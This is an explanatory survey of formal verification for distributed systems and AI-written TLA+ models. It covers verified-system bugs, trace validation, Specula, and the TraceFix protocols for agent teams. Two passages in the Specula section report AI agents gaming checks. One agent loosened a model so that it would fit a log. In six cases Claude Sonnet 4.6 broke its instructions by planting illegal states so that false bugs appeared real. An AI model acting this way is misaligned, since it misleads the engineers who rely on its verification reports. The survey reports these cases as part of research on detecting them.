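- After about 200 missed requests, the message was too big for the receiver's buffer and crashed the returning server.
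- After about 2,500, it exceeded the maximum size of a UDP message. Sending failed, and the leader stopped responding to its clients.
- With both of those problems fixed, more than 500,000 missed requests crashed the leader, because a recursive function used up its stack memory.

The recursive function was part of the verified core. Its proof establishes which list of requests it returns but not how much memory it needs. The same gap affected the simple list-length function in Mendez and Kampik's marketplace. The bug is especially harmful in a replicated system because the returning server can crash each server that takes over as leader, until none is left. IronFleet's developers had proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, but they had to limit the size of the server's state to do so.

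### Models that follow the textbook instead of the code

A model written separately from the code can also describe the wrong program. An article published by SIGOPS describes a team that asked the language model Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd's version of Raft. The result had correct syntax and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little that was specific to etcd.

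Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark to detect this. It asks an AI system to write TLA+ models of eleven pieces of software, with between 175 and 5,360 lines of source code. Four are locks and a buffer from an operating system called Asterinas. The others are distributed programs, including the Raft implementations in etcd and Redis and the procedure by which ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader. Each model goes through four tests:

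- *Syntax*: whether the model is valid TLA+.
- *Runtime*: what share of the model's actions TLC can execute without an error.
- *Conformance*: what share of the code's actions appear in recorded runs and agree with the model.
- *Invariants*: whether the model satisfies the safety and liveness properties expected of the system.

According to SIGOPS, leading language models scored close to 100 per cent on syntax in May 2026, but averaged only about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on invariants. Runtime scores ranged from 30 to 92 per cent. Nearly all the models could model the simple locks well, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25 per cent overall on Redis's Raft and a replication protocol called CURP.

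Two errors in a model of ZooKeeper's election, written by a version of Claude Sonnet, show what goes wrong. ZooKeeper's servers exchange votes marked with the number of the election round, and each server keeps a counter for its own round. If a server in round 1 receives a vote from round 2, the code first raises the counter to 2 and then processes the vote. Claude merged these operations into one action with the condition

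m.electionEpoch ≤ logicalClock[s]

which allows server *s* to process message *m* only if the message's round is no later than its own. In the model, a server in round 1 can therefore never process a vote from round 2, although this happens in every real election. A successful check would therefore give false assurance about how servers catch up.

The other error concerns data. ZooKeeper stores the votes a server has received in a table with one entry per sender, so a new vote overwrites the same sender's old one. Claude used a set and added each new vote to it:

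recvVotes′ = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}

Suppose server 2 first votes for itself and then for server 3. The code keeps only the vote for server 3, but the model keeps both, so it can count the outdated vote towards a majority that server 2 doesn't have.

SIGOPS classifies this as a model that enters states the real system never reaches. Extra states alone would cause only false alarms, but here the model has a false step in place of the real one, which replaces an old vote with a new one. A proof about the model therefore does not apply to the code.

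Specula, a later agent system from the team behind the benchmark, specialises in TLA+ models and achieves full conformance and invariant scores on the current tasks. But an accurate model does not guarantee correct code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports faults in programs based on Raft, a protocol that has had a formal specification for years.

### Properties that prove too little

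A property holds *vacuously* if it is true for a reason unrelated to the behaviour it should constrain. For example, "Every buyer who pays receives the item" holds vacuously in a marketplace where nobody can pay.

Chapar included an example in which one client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client that sees the post should also find the photo. The example's check should have reported a fault if the photo was missing, but it reported one if the post was empty. The check ran at a point in the program where the post had to read "Uploaded", so it could never report a fault, even if the photo was missing.

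AI-written models often have this problem. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading AI models from 2025 on writing TLA+ from descriptions of 100 systems. Of the 300 results, 30 passed TLC. Nine of those never left their initial state, although the originals did. Another nine were checked only against a type invariant, such as "the counter is a number", which does not restrict how the system behaves. Only the remaining 12 reached several states and satisfied a property about behaviour.

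Bisharat and colleagues also report that only five of the 30 passed a stricter test, but this result is hard to interpret. The test replaces the invariant with "true" and counts the original result as meaningful only if TLC then finds a failure. But every state satisfies "true", so a model that passed before should pass again unless it uses the invariant's definition elsewhere.

An engineer can run a more informative test by leaving the property unchanged and deliberately introducing a fault into the system. If verification still succeeds, the property does not rule out that fault. The engineer can also use the checker to try to prove that the important event, such as a purchase, never happens. If the proof succeeds, any property about what follows a purchase is vacuous.

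An impossible assumption has the same effect in a proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45. The system declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

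A property can also be meaningful but weaker than its author intended. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that must split a number C into factors A and B, with the specification A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets this specification, so for 14 it returns 1 and 14. Requiring that neither factor is 1 rules out this answer, but a program could still return −1 and −14.

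IronFleet's code recognised repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. A client that receives no reply sends its request again, so a server that does not recognise repeats could carry out one withdrawal twice. Fonseca and colleagues switched off this check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that, under the specification, a single request to IronFleet's example counter could leave it at any value.

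The developers replied that they knew about the omission. In their view, *linearizability*, the guarantee they had set out to prove, does not require a server to recognise repeats, and they added a code comment saying so. Both sides agreed on what the theorem proved but disagreed about what a user would expect it to prove.

Fonseca and colleagues then automated the search for such gaps with a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. Depending on the function, the tool took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to disable the recognition of repeats in code that still passed verification. Without guidance from a developer, the method can take many attempts because IronFleet's protocol and implementation need matching changes.

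### Errors in unverified code and in the checker

Verdi's clients send commands as text, separated by line breaks. The unverified code did not escape line breaks inside a command, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. The server would then send two replies to a client that expected one. From then on, the client matched replies to the wrong requests, so it asked for one value and received another. The verified core correctly carried out every command it received.

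The checker can also be wrong. IronFleet's verifier produced a report that gave the number of errors and, on a separate line, showed whether the underlying prover had crashed. The build tool read only the number, so if the prover crashed before it found any errors, any program passed, even one that asserted something false. In the version that Fonseca and colleagues downloaded, the prover always crashed because it came with incompatible libraries. The fault was in the code around the prover, not in its logic.

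*Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) reports a systematic search for errors in the TLA+ tools. The program FuzzTLA turns random bytes into TLA+ models and runs each model through both TLC and Apalache, which translates the search into logical formulas for a solver. If their results differ, at least one is wrong. FuzzTLA keeps the most useful models and alters them to produce the next generation. It also rewrites formulas into equivalent ones, which should not change a checker's result.

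After more than 90 rounds of testing with about 20 million models, Konnov had 110 findings. In 22 of them, a checker gave the wrong verdict. Of these, 17 involved Apalache, four involved TLC and one involved Manyan, a newer checker that Konnov tested only a few times. The other findings include slow performance and incorrect error codes.

Some of the wrong verdicts come from small differences in meaning. Part of Apalache rounded division results towards zero, whereas TLA+ rounds down, so −7 divided by 2 gave −3 instead of −4. In another case, Apalache treated a set as empty although it contained one element, the function with an empty domain. It therefore dropped some initial states and missed violations in the runs that start from them.

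FuzzTLA is designed to produce strange models, and many of them may trigger the same bug, so the 22 wrong verdicts from 20 million models don't measure the error rate in normal use. Konnov says nobody would write some of the faulty formulas by hand. But automatic translation could produce them, and AI-written replacements for TLC are now appearing quickly.

Comparing two checkers also cannot reveal a mistake that both make. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii explain that missed violations are the hardest errors to find in a tool that checks whether a compiler's optimisations are correct. One can find false alarms by examining each alarm the tool raises, but finding a missed alarm requires an input that is certainly wrong. Regehr and Livinskii produced such inputs by making small changes to random functions and keeping each original and changed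 version that gave different results when executed. FuzzTLA similarly builds a model from a known graph of states, so it can predict which invariants should fail.

### The dispute over program verification

Engineers can repair each of these faults, but several critics have argued that the problem is more fundamental and that no proof can show that a program will work.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof convinces mathematicians after others have read, restated, generalised and used it. Other mathematicians also find the mistakes, such as the flaw in an 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which took eleven years to find. They argued that this process cannot begin for program verifications, which are so long and dull that nobody will read them. They also thought that fully automatic verification was out of the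 question, and predicted that even if someone built an automatic verifier, its answer for any real program would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

This prediction was wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. AI systems now write proofs about protocols in industrial use, including many in the collection by Cheng and colleagues. De Millo and colleagues saw it as a defect that verifications are long but shallow. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, agrees that proofs of system correctness are long but shallow, but sees this as why machines can now produce them. These proofs may be incomprehensible, but Helwer considers that a minor drawback for anyone who trusts the proof checker.

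People still have to read the specification and the model. Outsiders who studied IronFleet's specification found the gap in it, which no proof checker could have detected. The social process that De Millo and colleagues describe is still necessary, but for a much shorter text than the proof.

They also made two arguments that have held up better. The first is that people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so at least one step between them cannot be a formal proof. The second is that comparing a program with its specification is informative only if the two were developed independently, whereas developers usually adjust each to fit the other.

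Fonseca and colleagues' explanation for the lack of protocol bugs also depends on independence. A verified component can violate its specification's intent only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching one. Two such mistakes are unlikely to match by chance, but a match is much more likely if one AI system reads the code and then writes the model, the specification and the proof, because a single misunderstanding can affect all of them. Tolmach and Klaus accept that this approach finds real bugs, but warn that it does not establish that the code is correct if nobody reviews the model and the specification.

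Smith's argument concerns the model. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

Smith explains that a computer system relates to the world through a model. The designers of the warning system did not include the moon in their model of what could cause a radar echo. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and both are written in terms of the same model, so a proof would not have exposed the omission. Smith therefore proposes to call such results proofs of "relative consistency". Simulations have the same limitation because they are also built from a model of the world. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety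 whom egdaylight quotes in a blog post, concludes that nearly all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

James Fetzer took the argument furthest in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine causes physical events, and logic alone cannot establish what a physical object will do. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

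The position Fetzer attacked had at least some support, although defenders of verification objected that nobody held it because the technical literature carefully describes the limits of proofs. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Lamport, in a comment on a 1979 *Letter to the Editor* that replied to De Millo and colleagues, concedes that verification had quite a few naive supporters at the time. He objects that De Millo and colleagues presented only two options, that unrealistic view and an engineering practice with no verification at all.

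The strongest reply to Fetzer and Smith is that a verification result is a conditional claim that the program meets its specification if the network, disk, compiler and processor behave as described. This claim can be a theorem even though its assumptions are about physical things. Engineers in other fields reason similarly. They can't prove that a steel beam has its rated strength, but they can test the beam and calculate whether a bridge will stand if the beam is that strong.

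The bugs in the verified systems support both sides. As Fetzer and Smith would expect, the proofs did not prevent servers from crashing or losing data. But most of the failed assumptions concerned small components with a clear task, which made them testable. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these components that detect 13 of the 16 bugs without testing the verified code. For Chapar, one can test the assumption that each message arrives exactly once by duplicating a message and checking how the system responds.

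The reply is weaker when nobody has written the assumption down. The tests do not detect Verdi's stack overflow, because nobody had stated that the proof depended on enough stack memory. The assumption about the moon was also implicit, and Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification would have exposed it. If someone had written down "only missiles return a strong echo", a reviewer could at least have disputed it. But a proof cannot show that the list of assumptions is complete, so Smith holds that proofs can supplement experience with the system in use but never replace it.

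## Checking a model against running code

To check whether a model matches a program, an engineer can run the program, record what it does and compare the record with the model. *Trace validation* automates the comparison by having a model checker search for a run of the model that fits the recorded log. SysMoBench's conformance scores come from a check of this kind. Some other methods monitor the environment while the system runs, and others prove theorems about the code itself, without a separate model.

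### Fitting a log to a model

Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, turn trace validation into an ordinary model-checking problem. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a logging call wherever the program completes something that counts as one step in the model, such as sending a message, taking a lock or writing to disk. The call records the time and the changes to some of the model's variables.
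2. Run the program and merge the logs of its processes in order of time.
3. Add a line counter to the model. The model may now take a step only if the step agrees with the current line of the log, and each step advances the counter.
4. Run TLC. If some run of the model reaches the end of the log, the log is compatible with the model.

The log can omit variables, for example because their values are too large to record or because the program handles them in encrypted form. For the omitted variables, TLC tries every value that the model allows.

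Suppose an item is for sale in the marketplace. The buyer sends a purchase request and the seller sends a withdrawal, once each. The mediator handles one message at a time. If the item is still listed, the mediator takes it off the list and, for a purchase, transfers it to the buyer. If the item is no longer listed, the mediator changes nothing. The program writes a four-line log that doesn't record what the messages contain:

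| Line | What the log records | States of the model that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent sends a message | Either the purchase or the withdrawal is in transit |
| 2 | An agent sends a message | Both are in transit |
| 3 | The mediator handles a message, and the item is no longer listed | Either the buyer owns the item and the withdrawal is waiting, or the seller owns it and the purchase is waiting |
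| 4 | The mediator handles a message, and the buyer owns the item | The buyer owns the item and nothing is waiting |

After line 3 of the log, TLC has two candidate states. In one, the seller still owns the item, so the model's mediator will refuse the purchase, which contradicts line 4. In the other, the buyer already owns it, so the mediator ignores the late withdrawal, which is consistent with line 4. TLC has therefore found a run of the model that matches the log.

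Cirstea and colleagues write S for the set of the model's finite runs and T for the set of runs that agree with the log, where anything the log omits can take any value. The log is compatible with the model if S ∩ T ≠ ∅. Requiring T ⊆ S would be too strict, because T contains absurd runs, such as one where a stranger owns the item at line 3.

Omitting information makes bugs easier to miss. Suppose the real mediator has a bug that lets it sell an item the seller has withdrawn. It handles the withdrawal at line 3 and the purchase at line 4, but it writes the same four lines as a correct mediator that handled the purchase first, so TLC accepts them. If line 3 also recorded the owner as "seller", no run of the model would fit, and the bug would be visible.

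### What a fitting log shows

If a log fits the model, the model allows at least one run consistent with it. This is much weaker than showing that the model includes every run of the deployed system. Cirstea and colleagues state that the method gives no formal guarantee of correctness, even if engineers have verified the model extensively. The method also does not check liveness, since every log is finite.

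A model that allows any step from any state fits every log, so fitting a log is no evidence that it matches the code. Milder versions of this problem arise in practice because engineers have to loosen the comparison when the code and the model divide work into different steps. In the Microsoft system described below, one message could both announce a new election term and deliver new log entries. The code handled both in one step but the model used two, so the engineers combined the model's two steps into one. The program's log never recorded lost messages, so they also allowed the model to lose messages before any step.

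If no run of the model fits the log, the fault may be in the code, the model or the logging. TLC cannot supply the usual counterexample because it has found no such run, so engineers look at the longest partial match and work out why it could not continue.

Cirstea and colleagues found discrepancies in every program they tried. Kuppe's *Validating System Executions With The TLAPlus Tools* lists a bug in an implementation of Raft. The implementation failed to round up when it divided the number of servers by two, so a candidate in a group of five could win with two votes.

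### Microsoft and MongoDB

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the effort involved in checking a model against running code. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is Microsoft's software for cloud services that must remain trustworthy even if the people operating the servers are not. It has about 63,000 lines of C++, and its servers agree on a shared log using a modified version of Raft.

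The team already had a test driver that ran several servers in a controlled order and simulated network faults. Adding 15 logging statements and improving the driver took about a day. Getting most of the logs to fit the model took another two engineer-months, spread over four months. The team spent most of that time extending TLC, finding ways to match the steps of the code and the model, and deciding whether each mismatch was a mistake in the code or the model. Later the team validated a second model, which describes what clients can observe. This took about one engineer-week and required no new logging, because the tests could obtain everything from CCF's public interface.

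TLC needs to find only one run of the model that matches the log, so the team had it follow each candidate run as far as possible before trying another. This cut the time to check one log from about an hour to less than a second.

The whole effort, which also included model checking and *simulation*, in which TLC samples long random runs, uncovered six serious bugs:

| Bug in CCF | How the team found it |
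|---|---|
| While the group's membership was changing, elections counted the votes of old and new members together, so two leaders were possible | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could commit entries from an earlier term without a check that Raft requires | Comparing the code with the model. Simulation later showed that the first repair was unsafe too |
| A leader could treat entries as committed after a follower had rejected them | Trace validation, then simulation |
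| A follower could delete committed entries | Investigating logs that did not fit |
| A follower could acknowledge entries that might not match the leader's | Further trace validation while repairing the previous bug |
| A retiring server could stop responding too early and leave the group stuck | Simulation, after the team made the driver and the model more realistic |

The bug involving rejections shows how the methods work together. A leader records how much of its log each follower is known to share. In the model, this number stayed the same when a follower rejected new entries, but an execution log showed that the code could lower it. This mismatch alone might have been harmless. The team changed one line of the model to match the code, and simulation then found a 34-state run that violated a main safety property. They turned this run into a test, which confirmed the bug in the real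 program.

Existing tests did trigger the bug that deleted entries, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation compares the program with the model at every recorded event, so it does not depend on well-placed assertions. Before the team introduced it, they had been correcting safety violations that existed only in the model, while the code contained bugs that model checking could not reveal.

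Howard and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt made at MongoDB. The engineers found a non-trivial bug, but they had trouble logging the program's state consistently and matching the size of its steps to the model's. Howard and colleagues believe that letting TLC infer missing values and combining the model's steps would have solved both problems.

### Operations that overlap in time

A log with one event per line may not list the events in the order in which they took effect. Suppose a call to buy an item runs from millisecond 0 to 5, and a call to withdraw it runs from 3 to 8. Either call could take effect first, regardless of which one the program logs first.

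*OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026) therefore records each operation's start and end times, which together form its *timebox*. If one operation ended before another began, TLC must keep them in that order. Otherwise it may try both orders. The log is valid if at least one permitted order is a run of the model. In the marketplace, OmniLink would accept a log with a successful purchase because the purchase could have come before the withdrawal. It would reject the log if the withdrawal had ended before the purchase began.

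With *n* overlapping operations, there can be *n*! orders to try. OmniLink tracks its progress through each order with one counter per thread, which records how many of that thread's operations it has placed. Its memory use per state therefore depends on the number of threads, not on the length of the log. Porcupine, an established checker, was often faster but ran out of memory in 42 per cent of attempts on logs with known bugs.

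OmniLink can also split one operation into several steps, which is necessary for a queue that removes a batch of items one by one while other threads are using it. Logging precise timestamps can hide bugs, because reading the clock between neighbouring operations prevents the processor from reordering their memory accesses. OmniLink can instead give a burst of operations one shared timebox, so that the processor can still reorder their memory accesses.

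The method found a previously unknown bug in BAT, a search tree that many threads can use at once. A function that checks whether the tree contains a key could read a version of the tree before that version was supposed to take effect. BAT already had a formal proof of correctness, but its creators confirmed the bug.

Hackett and colleagues also applied OmniLink to WiredTiger, MongoDB's default storage engine. They spent about a day adapting an existing TLA+ model, a week and a half writing a program that generated realistic calls, and four days keeping the model's state from growing too large. Both discrepancies they describe came from mistakes in the model. For example, the model required transactions to commit in timestamp order, but WiredTiger lets them commit in any order if they update different keys.

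Hackett and colleagues warn that an overly permissive model silently accepts buggy logs. They consider a precise but wrong model more useful because its failures can be investigated. They have not evaluated OmniLink on distributed systems. It relies on precise clocks, and the clocks of agents on different machines may differ.

### Specula: fitting the logs without allowing too much

Trace validation catches a model that omits something the code does, because the model will fail to fit a log. Model checking can catch a model that allows too much, which will fit the log but may violate an invariant. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods because an AI agent that has to pass only one of them can cheat.

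In Raft, a follower should replace entries at the end of its log only if they conflict with the leader's. To make a model of the Raft code in Kudu, a data store, fit a recorded run, an AI agent changed the model so that the follower always overwrote the end of its log. The model then fitted the run, but it also allowed a delayed message to erase an entry that the follower had already committed. The model checker TLC found that this violated the rule that servers never commit different entries at the same position. A correct repair, which overwrites only conflicting entries, fitted the run and passed TLC's check. CCF's code had contained a similar mistake.

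A model can pass both checks and still be incomplete. A model that contains the recorded runs and little else would fit every log and violate no invariant, but it would leave out the runs in which undiscovered bugs occur. Specula reduces this risk by deriving each action in the model from particular lines of code. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the model and the code can remain and hide bugs.

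When TLC reports a violation, the model, the invariant or the code may be wrong. Specula tries to determine which by reproducing the violation in the real program. It is allowed to call the program from outside and insert delays to force a particular order of events, but not to put the program directly into an illegal state. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5 per cent were real bugs and 48.8 per cent led to corrections of the model or its invariants, even though the models fitted all their logs.

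Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and, according to Cheng and colleagues, reproduced all of them in the code. Of these, 42 were already known but not yet fixed. Model checking found 200, and the AI found the other 49 while reading the code and building the model. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by the time of publication. Developers had not yet confirmed any of the 15 bugs in MongoDB. One confirmed bug, a deadlock in the library that the GCC compiler uses for parallel programs, had gone unnoticed since 2021.

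A full check of a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs using Claude Opus 4.8, while the same model found two on its own and three with standard TLA+ tools. Specula's results depend heavily on the language model. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found ten of the 62. In six cases, Sonnet violated its instructions by planting an illegal state in the running program, which made a false bug appear real.

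Specula also writes its own invariants. About 87 per cent of them cite the code or its comments as evidence, and 99 per cent are safety properties. Reading the code is often necessary because an implementation may deliberately differ from the textbook protocol. Textbook Raft, for example, commits an entry only after most servers have stored it on disk, but MongoDB offers a faster setting that requires only a copy in memory. However, if the code and its comments share a mistake, an invariant based on them may define the mistake as correct behaviour. De Millo and colleagues warned about this lack of independence.

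### Proving the designs of two Raft libraries

Specula searches for bugs, but finding no more does not prove that none are left. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) goes further by proving properties of models that match real code, namely the Raft libraries of etcd and HashiCorp. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it has published the artefacts for both libraries so others can examine them.

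Claude Fable 5.2 inferred the TLA+ models from the code. People chose which features to include and which scenarios to check, and reviewed the safety properties. Antithesis then alternated between model checking, trace validation of test runs and proof attempts. Each revealed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The team fixed the code and refined the models until every test run matched them and the proofs succeeded.

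The proofs establish Raft's main safety properties for both designs: each term has at most one leader, every new leader has all the committed entries, and no two servers apply different entries at the same position. These results go well beyond textbook Raft because the models include features such as snapshots and leadership transfer. The proofs also required models built for the purpose. The Specula project had produced models of the same two libraries for trace validation, but nobody had proved those models correct by 20 November 2026.

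Antithesis limits its claim to the features in the models and to the designs with its fixes and workarounds applied. Only the etcd model includes changes in the group's membership, so the HashiCorp proof does not cover them. Antithesis also names only safety properties, which a group that never elects a leader would satisfy.

The proofs are about the models, and only test runs connect the models to the code. Antithesis writes that it is not yet possible to verify such properties of production systems by reasoning directly about a programming language or machine instructions. The proofs do not cover code behaviour that the model does not allow and no test triggered.

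### Watching the real environment

Engineers can continue trace validation after a system goes into service. CCF's developers remove the extra logging from released versions, but *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes a tool at the monitoring company Datadog that continuously compares production behaviour with TLA+ models. The tool found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

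*Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (Silaş and Crăciun, 2026) describes a monitor that detects policy violations. Kubernetes is software that runs programs on a cluster of machines, and several teams often share one cluster. The monitor reads the cluster's audit log and raises an alert if, for instance, one team gains access to another's area. After a forbidden event, it updates its state to reflect what happened and continues, so it can detect later violations too, whereas a conventional model checker would stop at the first one.

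A monitor can also check the assumptions that a proof makes about the environment. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues developed this idea for the agent programs that AJPF checks. They describe the environment with a *trace expression*, a compact formula for the sequences of events that may occur. For the drone in still air, it could be

FLY = (use1 : FLY) ∨ (land : ε)

where the colon means "followed by", ∨ is a choice and ε is the end of the sequence. During flight, each step uses one unit of charge, and the flight may end in a landing. Before deployment, AJPF checks the agent against every sequence that the expression allows. During operation, a monitor follows the same expression and reports any event that it does not allow. Because both use one description, nobody has to keep a separate list of the assumptions behind the proof.

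If a headwind makes the drone use two units in one step, the monitor reports it immediately. From then on, the proof no longer guarantees that the drone will get home, though it still may. The system can then alert a person or switch to a simpler behaviour that engineers have verified under weaker assumptions. Engineers can later add the event to the expression and repeat the verification.

The monitor's report comes in time only if the drone still has enough charge to get home. Suppose the wind rises when the drone is ten steps from home with 40 units of charge. It can turn back safely, because the trip needs at most 20 units. If the wind rises just as the drone turns home from the same distance with 19 units, the monitor's report comes after the first step. The drone then has 17 units left for nine steps, which need 18, so it has to land somewhere else.

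A monitor cannot check every assumption. If the rescue robot's camera misses a person, a monitor that relies on the same camera will miss them too. No finite record can refute the assumption that every message eventually arrives, so engineers have to replace it with a deadline, such as "every message arrives within three seconds".

### Proofs about the code itself

The most thorough way to close the gap between model and code is to prove that the code refines the specification. IronFleet and Verdi did this for distributed systems in 2015. IronFleet's proofs cover safety and liveness and extend down to the bytes in the network packets. Verdi lets engineers prove a program correct under different assumptions about network faults, and was used to build the first formally verified implementation of Raft.

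Both systems are designed to simplify concurrency. In IronFleet, each server repeatedly runs one handler, which receives its messages before it sends any. As a result, any real interleaving of the servers' steps has the same effect as one in which each handler runs without interruption. The developers could verify each handler as ordinary sequential code, and separately prove that the protocol works for every order in which the handlers can run.

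These projects took experts a great deal of effort, and the proofs still depended on unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, most of them in that code. Howard and colleagues rejected this approach for CCF because they did not want to rewrite an existing C++ program. They also knew of no use of IronFleet or Verdi outside academic research.

AI has since made it easier to write proofs about existing code. In 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published machine-written proofs for 123 libraries in a project called OSS-Verify. Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code for similar work on libsignal, the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Such proofs can cover parts of an agent that are usually assumed correct in model checking, such as the libraries it uses to read or encrypt messages.

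According to Antithesis, however, both projects model only single-threaded code. In a system of agents, many faults arise between threads or between machines. In a single thread, nothing can happen between the mediator's check and its transfer, so a proof can correctly show that the mediator never sells an item that is not for sale. But if two threads run the same verified code for two buyers, both can complete the check before either transfers the item, and the mediator sells it twice.

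A proof about one agent's single-threaded code can still be part of a proof about the whole system if the agents, like IronFleet's servers, share no memory and each run one handler without interruption. The agent's proof then establishes its guarantee in an assume-guarantee argument. Engineers must also prove that the agents' guarantees together produce the required behaviour, in whatever order messages arrive.

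## Verifying teams of language-model agents

IronFleet's developers could prove how a server responds to each message because the server's code determines the response. A language-model agent's decisions come instead from a network with billions of weights, and the same request can produce different answers. Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will respond to every conversation it might face. Engineers who verify teams of these agents therefore concentrate on the protocol and software around the model, and leave the model's choices unspecified.

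### Decisions as free branches

Suppose several agents write a report together and one of them reviews the drafts. Its language model either approves a draft or asks for a revision. The formal model can leave this choice open:

either send("approved") or send("revise")

A model checker explores both branches under every order in which the other agents might act. If it finds no deadlock, the result holds whichever branch the language model takes, even if it would almost always approve. The open choice over-approximates the language model's behaviour, so it suits claims that something never happens.

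Modelling a language model's reply as a choice among listed branches doesn't suit claims that the team eventually finishes, because the reviewer agent may keep asking for revisions forever. A fairness assumption would rule this out only by assuming how the language model will choose, as in van Glabbeek's example of the unanswered telephone calls. The list of branches must also be complete. If the reviewer replies with a question that no other agent expects, the formal model doesn't cover that run.

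The message "approved" is the same whether the draft is excellent or cites sources that don't exist, so a proof of this kind covers the coordination between the agents but not the quality of their work.

### TraceFix: from a task description to a checked protocol

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, automated this approach. Their system takes a task description in ordinary English and proceeds in five steps:

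1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a *topology*, which lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels between them. For each channel it also lists the labels that messages may carry.
2. Claude writes each agent's behaviour in PlusCal, a notation that resembles program code and translates automatically into TLA+. Decisions appear as either/or branches.
3. TLC searches every branch and every order of steps. It looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread at the end. A channel may normally hold three messages, and TLC reports any run that would exceed the limit.
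4. If TLC finds a violation, Claude receives the counterexample and changes the PlusCal. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until TLC finds nothing.
5. Each agent's PlusCal goes word for word into the prompt of the language model that will act as that agent.

One of the hardest tasks is to produce a survey paper with seven agents: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. In Claude's first protocol, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a 97-step run in which the reviewer sends a researcher's section back for revision. The researcher asks the analyst for new figures, but the analyst has already stopped. The researcher waits for the figures, the reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer.

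Claude changed the analyst so that it accepts requests in any order and stops only when every researcher has finished. The reviewer had a similar fault, which needed a second repair. TLC then searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on 48 tasks (16 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty). Thirty protocols (62.5 per cent) passed TLC at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only four of the 16 hard tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with 14 of the 16 easy ones. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed at the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known way to prevent deadlock. Messages caused the difficulties, especially when agents could retry or return to an earlier stage.

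These figures show that counterexamples give a language model enough information to repair such protocols. The researchers tested one model on tasks they devised themselves, so the success rate may differ with other models or tasks.

### Four ways of running the result

Xia and colleagues then ran the teams in simulation, with two of OpenAI's smaller language models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, as the agents. They compared four arrangements over 3,456 runs and injected one or two faults into two-thirds of the runs. The table shows the gpt-5-mini results, with 432 runs in each row.

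| How the team runs | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monitored*: agents follow prompts, and a monitor rejects operations outside the topology | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| *Prompt-only*: the same prompts and tools, but no check against the topology | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| *Mediated*: a mediator carries out all lock and channel operations for the agents | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
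| *Chat-only*: agents coordinate in a shared chat room, without locks or channels | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In the chat room, 61.2 per cent of tool calls failed because another agent was already using the resource. With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated teams and by 30 to 36 points in the other two.

Xia and colleagues attribute this resilience to the verified protocol. But the prompt-only agents received the same protocol in their prompts, so the difference between them and the monitored agents measures the effect of the monitor.

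To isolate the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues ran a separate test on 15 tasks, comparing a protocol that had failed TLC with one that had passed for each task and using the monitor for both. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1 per cent) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1 per cent) with the verified ones. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6 to 82.1 per cent with verification. The benefit was smallest in runs without injected faults.

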